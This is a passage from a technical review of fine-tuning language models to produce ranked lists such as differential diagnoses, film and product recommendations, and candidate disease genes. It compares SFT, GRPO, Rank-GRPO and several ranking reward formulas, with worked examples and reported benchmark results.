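Every term except the one for y* is zero, and in that term the two probabilities cancel. The right-hand side has the same form as REINFORCE, with 1[y = y*] / π(y | x) in place of the reward. This reward is zero for every response except the reference answer, even for a list that differs from it by one synonym. The reward for the reference answer is larger when the answer is less likely. It is 2.5 if the answer's probability is 0.40, and 100 if its probability is 0.01.

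Dividing by the probability compensates for how rarely the model samples an unlikely answer. With a plain reward of 1, an answer with a probability of 0.01 appears in one sample in a hundred, so on average it contributes a hundredth of its SFT gradient. In the earlier SFT example, where pneumonia started at 0.40, one SFT step raised its logit by 0.60. With the same step size, REINFORCE would raise it by 0.24 on average. SFT can therefore teach a model an answer it would almost never give, and it does so equally well when the label is wrong.

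The equation is useful mainly because it shows that SFT gives improbable reference answers much more weight than a reward would. Wu and colleagues argue that the division in the equation makes gradients excessively large and training unstable. *GFT* (2026) similarly describes SFT as reinforcement learning with an extremely sparse reward and high variance. That description would fit a program that had to generate the reference answer by sampling. But SFT reads the answer from the dataset, and its gradient for one token never exceeds 1 on any logit.

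Wu and colleagues cancel the division by multiplying each token's loss by the token's probability, a method they call dynamic fine-tuning. They tested it on 100,000 mathematics examples. The average accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on five benchmarks was 15.9% before training, 18.0% after ordinary SFT and 31.6% after dynamic fine-tuning. But for a one-token answer, the new gradient equals the average REINFORCE gradient for a reward of 1, so it also pushes the model towards certainty. In the example of the hundred patients, the model would move towards predicting only pneumonia and lose the label frequencies that a ranking could use.

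*Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) points out another limit of the equivalence. When one applies it token by token, as dynamic fine-tuning does, the preceding text still comes from the dataset. A model in SFT therefore learns which diagnosis to write third after the teacher's first two, while in reinforcement learning it learns this after its own first two, which may be wrong.

### What negative advantages do to plausible alternatives

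*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes SFT as a policy gradient on a fixed dataset in which every advantage is 1. SFT therefore has no negative advantages like the −0.51 and −1.18 in the table above. It lowers the probability of alternative responses only because probabilities must add up to 1, whereas GRPO also directly lowers the probability of sampled responses with negative advantages.

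Chen, Yang and colleagues measured the consequences by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to predict a shopper's next product. They sampled single products in groups of sixteen, and produced the ranked list by sorting the whole catalogue by the model's probabilities. On office products, NDCG over the first ten results rose from 11.6% after SFT to 12.6% after GRPO, but the share of shoppers whose next product was among the first 500 results fell from 52.8% to 47.7%. The gain turned into a loss at about the twentieth result. Recall over long lists also fell on the other four datasets, but by much less.

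They attribute this to each shopper having only one label. A popular product such as black ink is plausible for many shoppers but is the recorded purchase of only a few. It gets a negative advantage each time it appears beside another shopper's label. Because the network treats similar shoppers alike, these penalties also apply to shoppers who would have bought the ink next. Experiments support this explanation. When the researchers set all negative advantages to zero, both the drop and the gain at the top of the list disappeared. When they kept only the negative advantages, the share of labels among the first 500 results fell by 19 to 21 percentage points.

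Their remedy adds a term to the loss that preserves the SFT model's relative scores for sixteen products outside the sampled group. On office products, it recovered 4.4 of the 5.1 lost points and kept the gain at the top of the list. A list of five diagnoses is well within the range where GRPO helped, so the lost points would matter mainly to someone who wanted a long list of candidates to check further. The mechanism could still affect heart failure, because training would penalize that diagnosis whenever the model listed it for a case labeled pneumonia.

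### When all samples score the same

If every response in a group has the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. If each list has probability ρ of containing the label, the probability that all eight lists in a group miss it is (1 − ρ)⁸, which is 92% for ρ = 0.01, 43% for ρ = 0.10 and 0.4% for ρ = 0.50. Very easy prompts have the same problem if the reward only checks whether the label is present, because all eight lists usually score 1. A reward that depends on the label's position can still give those lists different scores.

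The method's main limit is that it makes good lists more frequent only if the model already writes some. When SFT reduces coverage, it therefore leaves fewer prompts that a later round of reinforcement learning can use.

The limit affects a large part of real training data. In the shopping experiments, even after SFT, the recorded product was among the sixteen samples for 42% of training prompts on the best dataset and only 11% on the worst. Li and colleagues studied Reddit threads where someone asks for film recommendations and several people reply. The usual method scores lists against one person's reply at a time, and a reply names 2.4 films on average. In 55% of the comparisons, all eight lists had the same score.

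Scoring the lists against the films from all the replies cut this to 12.4%. Li and colleagues combined this scoring with sampling every request equally often. Across ten combinations of model and dataset, their method matched the usual method's 2,000-step results in 25% to 53% as many training steps. Discarding the groups without a signal and sampling replacements helped little and tripled the time per step. More generous scoring therefore worked better than filtering here, but it requires data with several human answers per question.

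### One advantage for a whole list

Ranked lists add a further difficulty because GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. Suppose the list with pneumonia in first place ends with "broken ankle". Its advantage is 1.52, so training makes "broken ankle" more likely along with "pneumonia". In the list without pneumonia, a sensible first item such as heart failure gets an advantage of −1.18, the same as the worst item below it.

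Zhu and colleagues, whose film recommender writes lists of twenty titles, consider GRPO fundamentally unsuited to such output. For any position k, they split a list's DCG into the part from earlier items and the part from position k onwards. The model writes from top to bottom, so the item at position k cannot affect the earlier part, but GRPO credits that item with the full DCG.

Over many samples, this misplaced credit cancels out. Once the first four items are in place, the reward they have earned doesn't depend on the fifth, so it acts like a baseline and adds nothing to the expected gradient for the fifth item. Individual samples still push the broken ankle up after good openings and down after bad ones. These pushes can be much larger than any from the fifth item's own reward, since a hit there adds only 0.39 to the DCG, against 1 for a hit in first place. The misplaced credit therefore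 adds noise without changing the training goal, and the noise is worst towards the end of the list.

### Rank-GRPO step by step

Zhu and colleagues' method, Rank-GRPO, gives each position its own advantage. The model first writes a group of lists for a conversation. The training program then goes through these steps:

1. *Relevance.* A film counts as 1 if it is among those the user responded to positively and has not appeared earlier in the list. Repeated films, films outside the catalogue and all others count as 0.
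2. *Return.* Each position gets a score called its return. In the "log" version, the return at position k is the DCG from position k to the end, so an item gets credit for itself and for what follows. In the simpler version, it is just the relevance of the item at position k.
3. *Advantage.* The program compares the return at position k with the returns at the same position in the other lists, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. All tokens of one title share the result.
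4. *Probability ratio.* PPO's ratio needs one probability per title. Rank-GRPO uses the geometric mean of the title's token probabilities, which for L tokens is the L-th root of their product.
5. *Penalties for length.* If a list ends early, the missing positions have a return of 0 and the token that ended the list gets −0.1. Each title beyond the twentieth also gets −0.1.

The geometric mean in the fourth step keeps long titles comparable with short ones. If an update raises the probability of every token by 5%, the product of the probabilities rises by 22% for a four-token title and by 80% for a twelve-token title. The geometric mean rises by 5% for both, so the same clipping range works for both. Zhu and colleagues clip the ratio to between 0.94 and 1.08 and add a KL penalty with β = 0.001.

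The table below applies the simpler version of the return to the four lists for the breathless patient. The second column repeats the GRPO advantages.

| Position of pneumonia | GRPO, all items | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.52 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0 | −0.58 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.17 | −0.58 | 1.73 | 0 | −0.58 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.51 | −0.58 | −0.58 | 0 | 1.73 | 0 |
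| Not in the list | −1.18 | −0.58 | −0.58 | 0 | −0.58 | 0 |

Pneumonia now gets a positive advantage wherever it appears, and a broken ankle in fifth place gets none. But in the top row, the second item gets −0.58 because another list had pneumonia in second place. The top list had already named pneumonia, and repeats count as 0, so no second item could have scored there. Any second item would have received the same −0.58, so this is noise again. Comparing only lists that begin with the same items would remove it, but Zhu and colleagues note that the number of samples needed grows combinatorially.

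The simpler version does not discount lower positions. The model learns to fill each position with the item most likely to score, given the items above it, which tends to put the most probable items first. During training, Zhu and colleagues saw relevance rise and then fall at positions 15 and 20, but keep rising near the top. They compare this to a system that first finds relevant films and then moves them up the list.

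### Results on film recommendation

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on Reddit-v2, a dataset of about 400,000 conversations in which people ask for films. They report NDCG over the twenty positions for three small open models. In the Rank-GRPO rows, the return at each position is the relevance of the item at that position.

| Training | Qwen2.5, 0.5B parameters | Llama-3.2, 1B | Llama-3.2, 3B |
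|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0021 | 0.0176 | 0.0580 |
| SFT | 0.0704 | 0.0819 | 0.0842 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 0.0945 | 0.1097 | 0.1170 |
| SFT, then Rank-GRPO | 0.1079 | 0.1153 | 0.1283 |
| Rank-GRPO without SFT | 0.0431 | 0.0884 | 0.1039 |

GPT-4o, which wrote the first drafts of the SFT lists, scored 0.1197 without training on the task. The largest of the three models beat that score after Rank-GRPO, but not after SFT alone. This was possible because the reward came from Reddit users' reactions rather than from GPT-4o.

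Most of the improvement over SFT came from reinforcement learning itself. Although plain GRPO divides credit poorly, it achieved 64% of the total gain in the smallest model, 83% in the middle one and 74% in the largest. Rank-GRPO's additional gain has two sources, because the simpler return changes both what the model optimizes and how training divides credit. The log version keeps DCG as the goal and mainly changes how credit is divided. It scored 0.1017, 0.1134 and 0.1239 in the three models, between half and two thirds of the way from GRPO to the best version.

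If GRPO's noise is worst near the end of the list, better credit assignment should help most there. The test results do not show this clearly. In the two smaller models, recall rose by about the same proportion over the first five positions as over all twenty. In the largest model, it rose by 14% over the first five and by 8% over all twenty.

Clipping the geometric-mean ratio cannot affect these figures, because the ratio is always 1 when each sample is used for only one training step. Zhu and colleagues also ran a version that used each batch of samples for two steps. Every method did the same or worse than with one step, but Rank-GRPO's lead over GRPO grew for all three models, as one would expect if the ratio helps. For the middle model, the lead grew from 0.0056 to 0.0104.

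The methods ranked in the same order on ReDial, a smaller set of film conversations, where the smallest model scored 0.1590 after SFT, 0.1971 after GRPO and 0.2252 after Rank-GRPO. On Reddit-v2, SFT had taught the models to name films from the catalogue more than 99% of the time. Both kinds of reinforcement learning had the side effect of gradually lowering this rate, GRPO faster than Rank-GRPO.

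Li and colleagues later repeated the comparison between SFT and Rank-GRPO on Reddit-v2 with seven models of 2 to 35 billion parameters. Recall over twenty films was 15% to 18% after SFT and 21% to 25% after 2,000 steps of Rank-GRPO. They also tried SFT on all the films people had suggested in reply to each request. For the models with 2 and 4 billion parameters, this version's recall was 6.6 and 7.9 points lower than with reinforcement learning on the same films. Better labels than GPT-4o's lists therefore do not fully explain the advantage of the reward.

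The credit problem can arise even within a single item. *SAPO* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies models that identify a product by three codes, from a broad category to a specific article, and write a passage of reasoning for each code. A reward for the complete identifier gives 0 whether two of the codes are correct or none are. SAPO instead scores each code separately and applies the resulting advantage only to that code and its passage of reasoning.

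On the video games dataset, NDCG over ten results was 0.0466 before reinforcement learning. It fell to 0.0256 with GRPO and rose to 0.0529 with SAPO. Either half of SAPO, the separate scores or the separate advantages, was enough to prevent the fall. On the two other datasets, GRPO did not lower NDCG, but SAPO still did better. The effect of dividing credit varies a lot between datasets, and plain GRPO can make rankings much worse when exact matches are rare.

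### What the SFT stage contributes

The last row of the Reddit-v2 table gives the results of Rank-GRPO without SFT. The smallest model improved twentyfold but stayed well below the level that SFT alone reached. Before training, its lists of twenty contained only 0.2% of the films that users liked, so there was very little to reward. The two larger models started with better lists, and for them Rank-GRPO alone beat SFT alone, though combining the two worked best. Leaving out SFT lowered the final score by 60% for the smallest model, 23% for the middle one and 19% for the largest.

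An SFT warm start helped every model, and the weakest one needed it most. The comparison does not isolate which part of SFT was responsible. The reference lists taught the models the required format, which films the catalogue contains, and GPT-4o's judgement of what suits a request. A stronger model that already follows the format and has learned the catalogue might gain less.

It is also unclear how long the SFT stage should last. Zhu and colleagues' validation loss stopped improving after about 800 steps, but they started reinforcement learning from step 1,500 to help the models remember the catalogue better. The mathematics experiments showed that longer SFT can reduce coverage, and reinforcement learning has less to compare when the samples in a group are less varied.

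In *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's score after SFT poorly predicts its score after reinforcement learning. They trained models on logic puzzles with many variants of the SFT loss, then gave them all the same reinforcement learning. For one model with 1.7 billion parameters, the variant that scored best after SFT scored worst after reinforcement learning.

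They attribute this to the reference answers, which another model wrote and which often continue in ways that the trained model would rarely choose. SFT therefore puts effort into text that the model will hardly ever sample. Their method, PEAR, gives a token less weight if the trained model is much less likely than the original writer to produce the rest of the answer. After PEAR and reinforcement learning, the 1.7-billion-parameter model solved 38.3% of the puzzles on the first attempt, compared with 13.1% after ordinary SFT and the same reinforcement learning.

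Logic puzzles have one checkable answer, and nobody has shown that the same reversal occurs with ranked lists. But training a much smaller model on lists written by GPT-4o involves the same kind of mismatch. A developer choosing between SFT checkpoints for a recommender or diagnostic model would do better to compare them after reinforcement learning than before it.

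## Reward functions for ranked lists and the lists they favour

Policy-gradient training makes high-scoring lists more common, so the lists a model learns to write depend on the formula for the score. Two formulas that reward correct diagnoses can favour different lists. One may favour a single diagnosis, and the other a list of every disease the model can name. Developers can often predict which list a formula will favour before training by working out which has the highest expected reward.

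Take another breathless patient. Among patients with this description, suppose hospitals record heart failure for 50%, pneumonia for 30% and a COPD flare-up for 15%, while seven rarer conditions share the remaining 5% equally. If a reward gives wᵢ points to a list with the label at position i, and 0 to a list without it, the expected reward is

E = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

where pᵢ is the probability that the item at position i is the label. The list with the highest E is the one a model would write if it knew these probabilities and training had run its full course. Real training stops earlier, and it can only reinforce lists that the model already samples, so the formula predicts the direction of change better than the end point.

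### Rewards that never punish length

The simplest reward gives 1 if the label is anywhere in the list. All the weights are 1, so E is the sum of the listed conditions' probabilities: 0.5 for heart failure alone, 0.8 with pneumonia added, 0.95 with COPD, and 1 for all ten conditions. Reordering the list or adding an irrelevant eleventh item doesn't change E. Without a limit on length, naming more diseases can raise the reward but never lower it. *On the Robustness of Answer Formats in Medical Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that rewards for lists led some models to write more than a hundred items.

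With top-1 accuracy as the reward, any list that begins with heart failure has an expected reward of 0.5, whatever follows. The model therefore faces no penalty for adding items, but it also has no incentive to choose them well.

Reciprocal rank uses the weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The expected reward is 0.5 for heart failure alone, 0.5 + 0.3/2 = 0.65 with pneumonia in second place, and 0.65 + 0.15/3 = 0.70 with COPD in third. This time the order matters. If the item at position i is less probable than a later one at position j, swapping them changes the expected reward by

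(pⱼ − pᵢ)(1/i − 1/j)

Both factors are positive, so the swap always raises the expected reward, and the best order is from most to least probable. The same three diagnoses in reverse order would earn only 0.47. Longer lists are still not penalised, but the benefit of adding items soon becomes tiny: the seven rare conditions together raise the expected reward from 0.70 to 0.71. Reciprocal rank therefore favours long lists much less strongly than a reward for the label appearing anywhere in the list.

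### Charging for each item

The obvious remedy is to subtract a cost c for every item. With reciprocal rank, an item at position i adds pᵢ/i to the expected reward and costs c, so it is worth including only if

pᵢ / i > c

For the three diagnoses, pᵢ/i is 0.5, 0.15 and 0.05. With a penalty of 0.1 per item, the best list has two diagnoses and an expected reward of 0.45, compared with 0.40 for a list of one or three. A penalty of 0.2 shortens the best list to heart failure alone, and a penalty of 0.04 extends it to all three diagnoses, including COPD.

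Combining the per-item penalty with reciprocal rank can produce a shorter list for a harder case than for the patient with probable heart failure, although a list of alternatives would be more useful in the harder case. Suppose the harder case has five diagnoses with a probability of 0.18 each. At a penalty of 0.1, the first is worth including, but the second adds only 0.09, so the best list has one item. A reward for the label appearing anywhere in the list avoids this, because an item is worth including whenever its probability exceeds the penalty. At the same penalty, the harder case gets all five diagnoses and the easier one gets three. However, this reward does not favour any particular order.

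GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so even a tiny penalty per item can shorten lists considerably. Suppose the model writes four lists with three, four, five and six items, and all of them miss the label. Their rewards differ only because of length, so their advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, whether the penalty per item is 0.1 or 0.001. Training then favours shorter lists on cases where the model has not yet found the answer.

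*On the Robustness of Answer Formats in Medical Reasoning Models* proposes multiplying the reward by a length penalty instead of subtracting the penalty. A list without the label then scores 0 at any length, so groups that miss the label no longer push the model towards short lists. An extra item is worthwhile if it raises the expected reward by a larger proportion than the penalty lowers it. In the example, pneumonia raises the expected reciprocal rank by 30% and COPD by 8%. If each extra item reduced the reward by 10%, the best list would again have two items.

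Developers can also set the list length themselves, as Zhu and colleagues did by asking for exactly twenty films and penalizing lists of any other length. This is simple, but easy and hard cases then get equally long lists.

### Choosing the weights by hand

*SkinFlow* assigns a weight to each position in a fixed-length list. The reward is the weight of the first position whose diagnosis the judge accepts as a match. Further matches earn nothing, so a model that lists both "shingles" and "herpes zoster" wastes a position that another disease could have filled.

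The formula does not specify the weights. For a model with the correct probabilities, any weights that fall from each position to the next give the same best list, because the swapping argument holds for all of them. The exact weights still matter in training because a model cannot improve everything at once, and they determine how much each improvement raises the reward.

*Reason-to-Recommend* (2025) trains a model to recommend products, using a reward that depends on the label's position in the list: 1.0 for first place, 0.7 for second or third, 0.5 for fourth or fifth, 0.2 for sixth to tenth, and 0 otherwise. The table compares how much a list's score rises under three rewards when the label moves up.

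| Change in the label's position | Reciprocal rank | DCG | *Reason-to-Recommend* |
|---|---|---|---|
| From second to first | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| From third to second | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0 |
| From missing to fifth | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.50 |

With reciprocal rank, moving a label from second place to first raises the reward two and a half times as much as adding a missing label in fifth place. With the hand-chosen weights, which are flatter, adding the missing label raises the reward more. Reciprocal rank therefore suits a user who acts on the first item, while the hand-chosen weights suit one who checks the whole list.

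*Reason-to-Recommend* gives equal weight to all positions within a step, so the reward is the same whichever order the second and third items are in, and a label's fall from sixth to tenth place does not lower it. *RRCM* (2026), another recommendation system, produces similar steps by adding up separate bonuses for having the correct item in the top 1, 5, 10, 50 and 100. If each bonus were 0.2, first place would earn 1, second to fifth place 0.8, sixth to tenth 0.6, and so on.

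The total reward in *Reason-to-Recommend* is twice the ranking score plus a reasoning bonus, which is the number of reasoning steps divided by four, capped at 1. A response with four steps and no correct product therefore gets 1 point out of a possible 3. The stated aim is to avoid both too few steps and unnecessary ones, but the formula does not penalize steps beyond the fourth.

*SkinFlow*'s results are consistent with a reward that also credits correct answers in lower positions. On an internal set of about 200 images, its 7-billion-parameter model had lower top-1 accuracy than GPT-5.2 (36.6% against 39.1%) but higher top-6 accuracy (79.2% against 68.8%). But the two models differ in many other ways, and *SkinFlow* has no version trained only for first place, so the comparison can't show how much the weights contributed.

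The model also writes a probability beside each disease, but the reward ignores these numbers. In one example, the model gives acne 0.95 and another disease on the same list 0.70. These add up to more than 1, so they cannot both be right if only one diagnosis is correct.

Position can affect the reward even when the model doesn't write a list. In *Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) have a model propose sixteen different products for each shopper, one per response. A plain reward for the recorded purchase treats all the wrong products the same, so the researchers add larger penalties for wrong products to which the model gives a higher probability. The penalties add up to −1. In a group of four where the recorded purchase is the third most probable, the most probable product would get −0.49, the second −0.31 and the last −0.21.

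With these penalties, even a group that misses the label provides a training signal, because training makes the model's most probable proposal less likely and its least probable one more likely. This helps if the most probable proposal is a mistake. But if it is a plausible product that the shopper hasn't bought yet, training penalizes the best alternative most. Tan and colleagues report gains of 27%, 12% and 9% over earlier recommenders on three datasets, but these figures are for the whole method, which also changes how the model samples products.

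### A reward whose weights add up to one

Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, designed a reward to favour lists that are both short and well ordered. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to diagnose diseases from descriptions of tissue samples. In a first round, the model lists possible diagnoses and proposes tests. In a second round, it receives test results and gives a final diagnosis. If the label is at position i in a list of n diagnoses, the reward is

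R = e^(−i/τ) / (e^(−1/τ) + e^(−2/τ) + … + e^(−n/τ))

The parameter τ controls how fast the weights fall. When τ is 0.8, the weights are 0.78 and 0.22 in a list of two, and 0.73, 0.21 and 0.06 in a list of three. The denominator is the sum of the numerators for all n positions, so the weights add to 1.

Hua and colleagues prove that the reward is higher when the label comes earlier, and that a shorter list gets a higher reward than a longer one with the label at the same position. The second proof assumes that both lists contain the label. In practice, a shorter list is more likely to miss it, and the expected reward reflects that risk.

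Because the weights add up to 1, the expected reward is a weighted average of the items' probabilities, which cannot exceed the largest of them. The list with the highest expected reward therefore contains only the most probable diagnosis. In the example, heart failure alone has an expected reward of 0.5. Adding pneumonia lowers this to 0.78 × 0.5 + 0.22 × 0.3 = 0.46, and adding COPD as well lowers it to 0.44. This is true for any τ and any degree of uncertainty. Even if the two most likely diagnoses had probabilities of 0.20 and 0.19, the model would maximise its expected reward by naming only the first.

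The table shows the expected reward for the same patient under different formulas, with the items in descending order of probability.

| Reward | 1 item | 2 items | 3 items | 10 items | Best length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label anywhere | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.00 | All ten |
| Label first | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Any |
| Reciprocal rank | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.71 | All ten |
| Reciprocal rank, minus 0.1 per item | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.40 | −0.29 | Two |
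| Normalised exponential, τ = 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.43 | One |
| Normalised exponential, τ = 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.34 | One |

The models that Hua and colleagues trained did not write one-item lists. The researchers compared four versions of the reward on 386 test cases. The first gives 1 for a hit and 0 otherwise. The other three use the exponential formula, with τ set separately for cases with only the initial information and cases with test results.

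| Reward | Average length of first list | First list contains the label | Final diagnosis correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for a hit, 0 otherwise | 9.56 | 62.4% | 31.4% |
| τ = 0.8 for all cases | 8.66 | 65.2% | 32.5% |
| τ = 1.5 for all cases | 7.25 | 57.2% | 31.6% |
| τ = 0.8 initially, 1.5 with test results | 7.39 | 64.8% | 38.2% |

As expected from the formula, the exponential reward shortened the lists, and a higher τ shortened them further. But the average never fell below seven items, and there are several likely reasons.

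The prompt asks the model to work out all possible diagnoses and to list no more than ten, so one-item lists are probably rare among the samples. The reward also differs little between long lists. At τ = 0.8, cutting the patient's list from ten items to three raises the expected reward by only 0.01. At τ = 1.5 the gain is 0.05, which may be why lists became shorter at that setting.

The reward for tests also discourages very short lists. The model earns an extra 0.1 if a judge finds that its proposed tests can tell the listed diagnoses apart. If the judge withholds this bonus when there is only one diagnosis, heart failure alone still earns 0.5, while heart failure and pneumonia with a suitable test earn 0.56 at τ = 0.8. Two diagnoses then earn more than one whenever their probabilities differ by less than about 0.45. The bonus can explain why a model lists a second diagnosis, but not a seventh,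 since three would earn only 0.54. A separate penalty of 0.3 for vague or contradictory diagnoses makes long lists riskier, so it doesn't explain them either.

Examples from the trained model suggest that many of the later items are padding. For a patient with Kaposi sarcoma, a tumour of the blood vessels, the model listed ten diagnoses, but Kaposi sarcoma was not among them. Eight began with "metastatic", including "metastatic lipoma", although a lipoma is a benign tumour. The model reached the right diagnosis in the second round, after tests found the virus that causes the disease.

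Hua and colleagues describe the reward of 1 for a hit as the limit of their formula as τ approaches zero. In that limit, however, the weight of first place approaches 1 and all other weights approach 0, so the formula rewards only top-1 accuracy. A reward for a hit anywhere in the list is different. One would expect it to favour long lists, which fits the average of 9.56 items out of a maximum of ten.

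The best version overall used the lower τ for initial cases and the higher τ when test results were available. It got 38.2% of final diagnoses right, about six percentage points more than the others, and its lists for initial cases included the label almost as often as those of the best other version. Using the higher τ for cases with test results also seems to have shortened the lists for initial cases, from 8.66 to 7.39 items. Length alone doesn't explain the accuracy, since the version with τ = 1.5 for all cases wrote lists of nearly the same length but included the label less often.

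In the same study, the researchers also used SFT to train a model of the same size on responses from DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, keeping only those that contained the correct diagnosis. This model included the correct diagnosis in 49.6% of its first lists and got 30.1% of final diagnoses right, compared with 64.8% and 38.2% for reinforcement learning. Longer lists could explain some of the difference in the first figure. A larger model with 32 billion parameters got 48.9% of final diagnoses right after SFT, so model size affected that result more than the choice of method.

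### Ranking the genes behind a disease

The best-known use of a ranked-list reward is OpenAI's demonstration *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, broadcast in December 2024. OpenAI trained o1-mini, a small reasoning model, to identify the mutated gene that caused a patient's rare disease. A computational biologist at Berkeley Lab and his collaborators built the dataset from case reports in hundreds of scientific publications. Each example gave the patient's symptoms, symptoms the patient did not have, and the gene responsible. The model had to list possible genes, starting with the most likely, and explain its choice.

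A grading program scored each list by the position of the recorded gene. First place scored 1, second place about 0.7, and lower places gradually less, down to 0. There were about 1,100 training examples. No correct gene in the validation data was also a correct gene in the training data, so the model couldn't succeed by memorizing which gene goes with which symptoms.

On about 200 test cases, o1-mini put the correct gene first 17% of the time before fine-tuning and 31% afterwards. The larger o1, without fine-tuning, did so 25% of the time. The Decoder's *OpenAI unveils reinforcement fine-tuning to build specialized AI models for complex domains* reports that the fine-tuned model listed the correct gene at any rank in up to 45% of cases.

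The improvement over the untrained o1-mini is unlikely to be due to chance, but the lead over o1 is only about twelve cases, which chance could plausibly produce in a sample of this size. OpenAI didn't train a version with SFT or another reward, so the demonstration shows that the method can work but not that the ranked reward was responsible. OpenAI also didn't compare the model with existing software for finding disease genes. The biologist said that such tools normally use the patient's genome, which the model did not have, and that the best near-term solution was probably to combine the two. A later rare-disease study described by OpenAI did this by adding a model to existing genomic software, and it asked the model to explain the evidence instead of only returning a ranked gene.

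A blog post, *Recreating OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning demo with Llama models*, made the missing comparison between rewards on a related task. Its data came from studies that compare the DNA of people with and without a disease to find a region of the genome that differs. The region usually contains several genes, and the model had to rank these by relevance, given the name of the disease. Unlike OpenAI's task, this is reranking, so the correct gene is always among the candidates.

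The author trained Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO on about 600 examples, using reciprocal rank as the reward. On about 270 test examples, top-1 accuracy rose from 0.24 to 0.50, about the same as the 0.48 of a Llama model almost nine times larger. A second version, which received a reward of 1 only if the correct gene came first, reached 0.48, not significantly different from 0.50. But the model trained on reciprocal rank was significantly more accurate at top-5 and larger cutoffs.

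The expected rewards predict this pattern. Both formulas favour putting the most likely gene first, so neither has an advantage at that position. Only reciprocal rank also rewards ordering the remaining genes well. Partial credit for lower positions improved the rest of the list without visibly worsening the choice of first gene.

The gain from 0.24 to 0.50 overstates what the model learned about genes. In 36% of the test examples, the untrained model ran out of tokens while reasoning, before it could write a list. Asking it to reason in 200 words or less nearly eliminated this problem and raised its accuracy to 0.38 without any training. From that baseline, reinforcement learning added 12 points instead of 26. The shorter prompt made no difference to the model trained on reciprocal rank, but it lowered the other trained model's accuracy from 0.48 to 0.38. The reciprocal rank reward may therefore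 have produced a more robust model, though the evidence is one training run for each reward.

The post also describes a formatting penalty that in effect penalized each item in the list. The author first tried models with 3 billion parameters, which had trouble with the required format, and added a penalty for unnecessary text in the list of genes. Every additional gene gave a model with poor formatting another chance to incur the penalty. Llama 3B soon learned to avoid it by naming a single gene, so it no longer ranked anything. The 8-billion-parameter model could follow the format and didn't need the penalty.

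### The status of OpenAI's platform

OpenAI's developer guide, *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, recommends the method for tasks on which experts agree and which a model cannot solve by guessing. A lucky guess earns the same reward as an answer reached by correct reasoning, so training also reinforces the wrong reasoning behind the guess. Lucky guesses are harder to avoid in ranked lists, because each additional item is another guess. Reciprocal rank reduces this problem by giving less credit to a lucky fifth item than to a correct first one.

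Developers can no longer repeat the gene demonstration on OpenAI's platform. According to *Deprecations*, OpenAI removed o1-mini in October 2025. The guide names only o4-mini for reinforcement fine-tuning, and OpenAI scheduled that model and its fine-tuned versions to shut down on October 23, 2026. OpenAI's November list of upcoming shutdowns no longer includes o4-mini, so reinforcement fine-tuning probably has no supported model left.

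The rest of the fine-tuning platform is closing in stages. In May 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting organizations that had never used it, and in July it excluded those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create new training jobs until January 6, 2027. Their existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires the base models. The Llama recreation used public data and code, and its author put the cost of a full training run at about $50.

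## A controlled comparison on medical questions

OpenAI's gene demonstration had no SFT version, and Zhu and colleagues used SFT mainly to prepare their models for reinforcement learning. Taveekitworachai and colleagues compared the two methods more directly. They used each method to train versions of one open model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on multiple-choice questions, short answers and ranked lists, then tested every version on all three formats.

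The first version of the study, published in September 2025, concluded that RFT works better on formats a model hasn't trained on. The revised version, from January 2026, concluded that SFT is the more stable method. The results in the first version favour SFT in two of the three formats. Those results also show that changing the prompt or reward could matter as much as choosing between SFT and RFT.

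### Data, rewards and tests

The training data were 19,778 multiple-choice exam questions. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) had used them in *Beyond Distillation* to train AlphaMed, a medical model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. For the short-answer and list formats, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini rewrote the questions to make sense without their options and rejected those that could not be rewritten this way, which left 14,382.

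SFT also needed reference answers, which the 30-billion-parameter teacher wrote for all three formats. The answers that passed GPT-4o-mini's check covered 16,591 multiple-choice questions, 9,416 short-answer questions and 9,705 list questions. The list models therefore learned from a third fewer questions under SFT than under RFT. But SFT models could copy the teacher's reasoning, which RFT did not provide.

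For RFT, the researchers used GRPO with eight samples per question and no KL penalty. They trained five models, each with its own reward for correctness:

- *Multiple choice:* 1 for the correct option.
- *Short answer:* 1 if the text of the label appears anywhere in the answer.
- *List, label anywhere:* 1 if the text of the label appears in any item.
- *List, reciprocal rank:* the same text match, divided by the position of the first matching item.
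- *List, judge:* reciprocal rank again, but GPT-4.1 mini decides which item matches.

The prompts told the model to reason between two tags before answering. Correct use of the tags earned half of the total reward.

The test questions came from four medical benchmarks. MedQA and MedMCQA had also supplied the training questions, while MedXpertQA and the health part of MMLU-Pro were not used in training. GPT-4.1 mini judged the short answers and lists, using long instructions designed to prevent models from gaming the grading. For example, an item counted as wrong if it named several conditions or was too vague, such as "infection".

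Many of the recorded answers in the MedMCQA test set are probably wrong. All fifteen existing models tested scored below 25% on its four-option multiple-choice questions, which is worse than random guessing. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 94% of MedQA right but only 19% of MedMCQA. GPT-4.1 mini also rewrote 97% of the MedQA test questions without their options, but only 35% of those from MedMCQA. Errors in the recorded answers would lower every multiple-choice average in the study and weaken any comparison between a model's multiple-choice score and its score in another format. Comparisons between models in the same format should be less affected.

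### The main results

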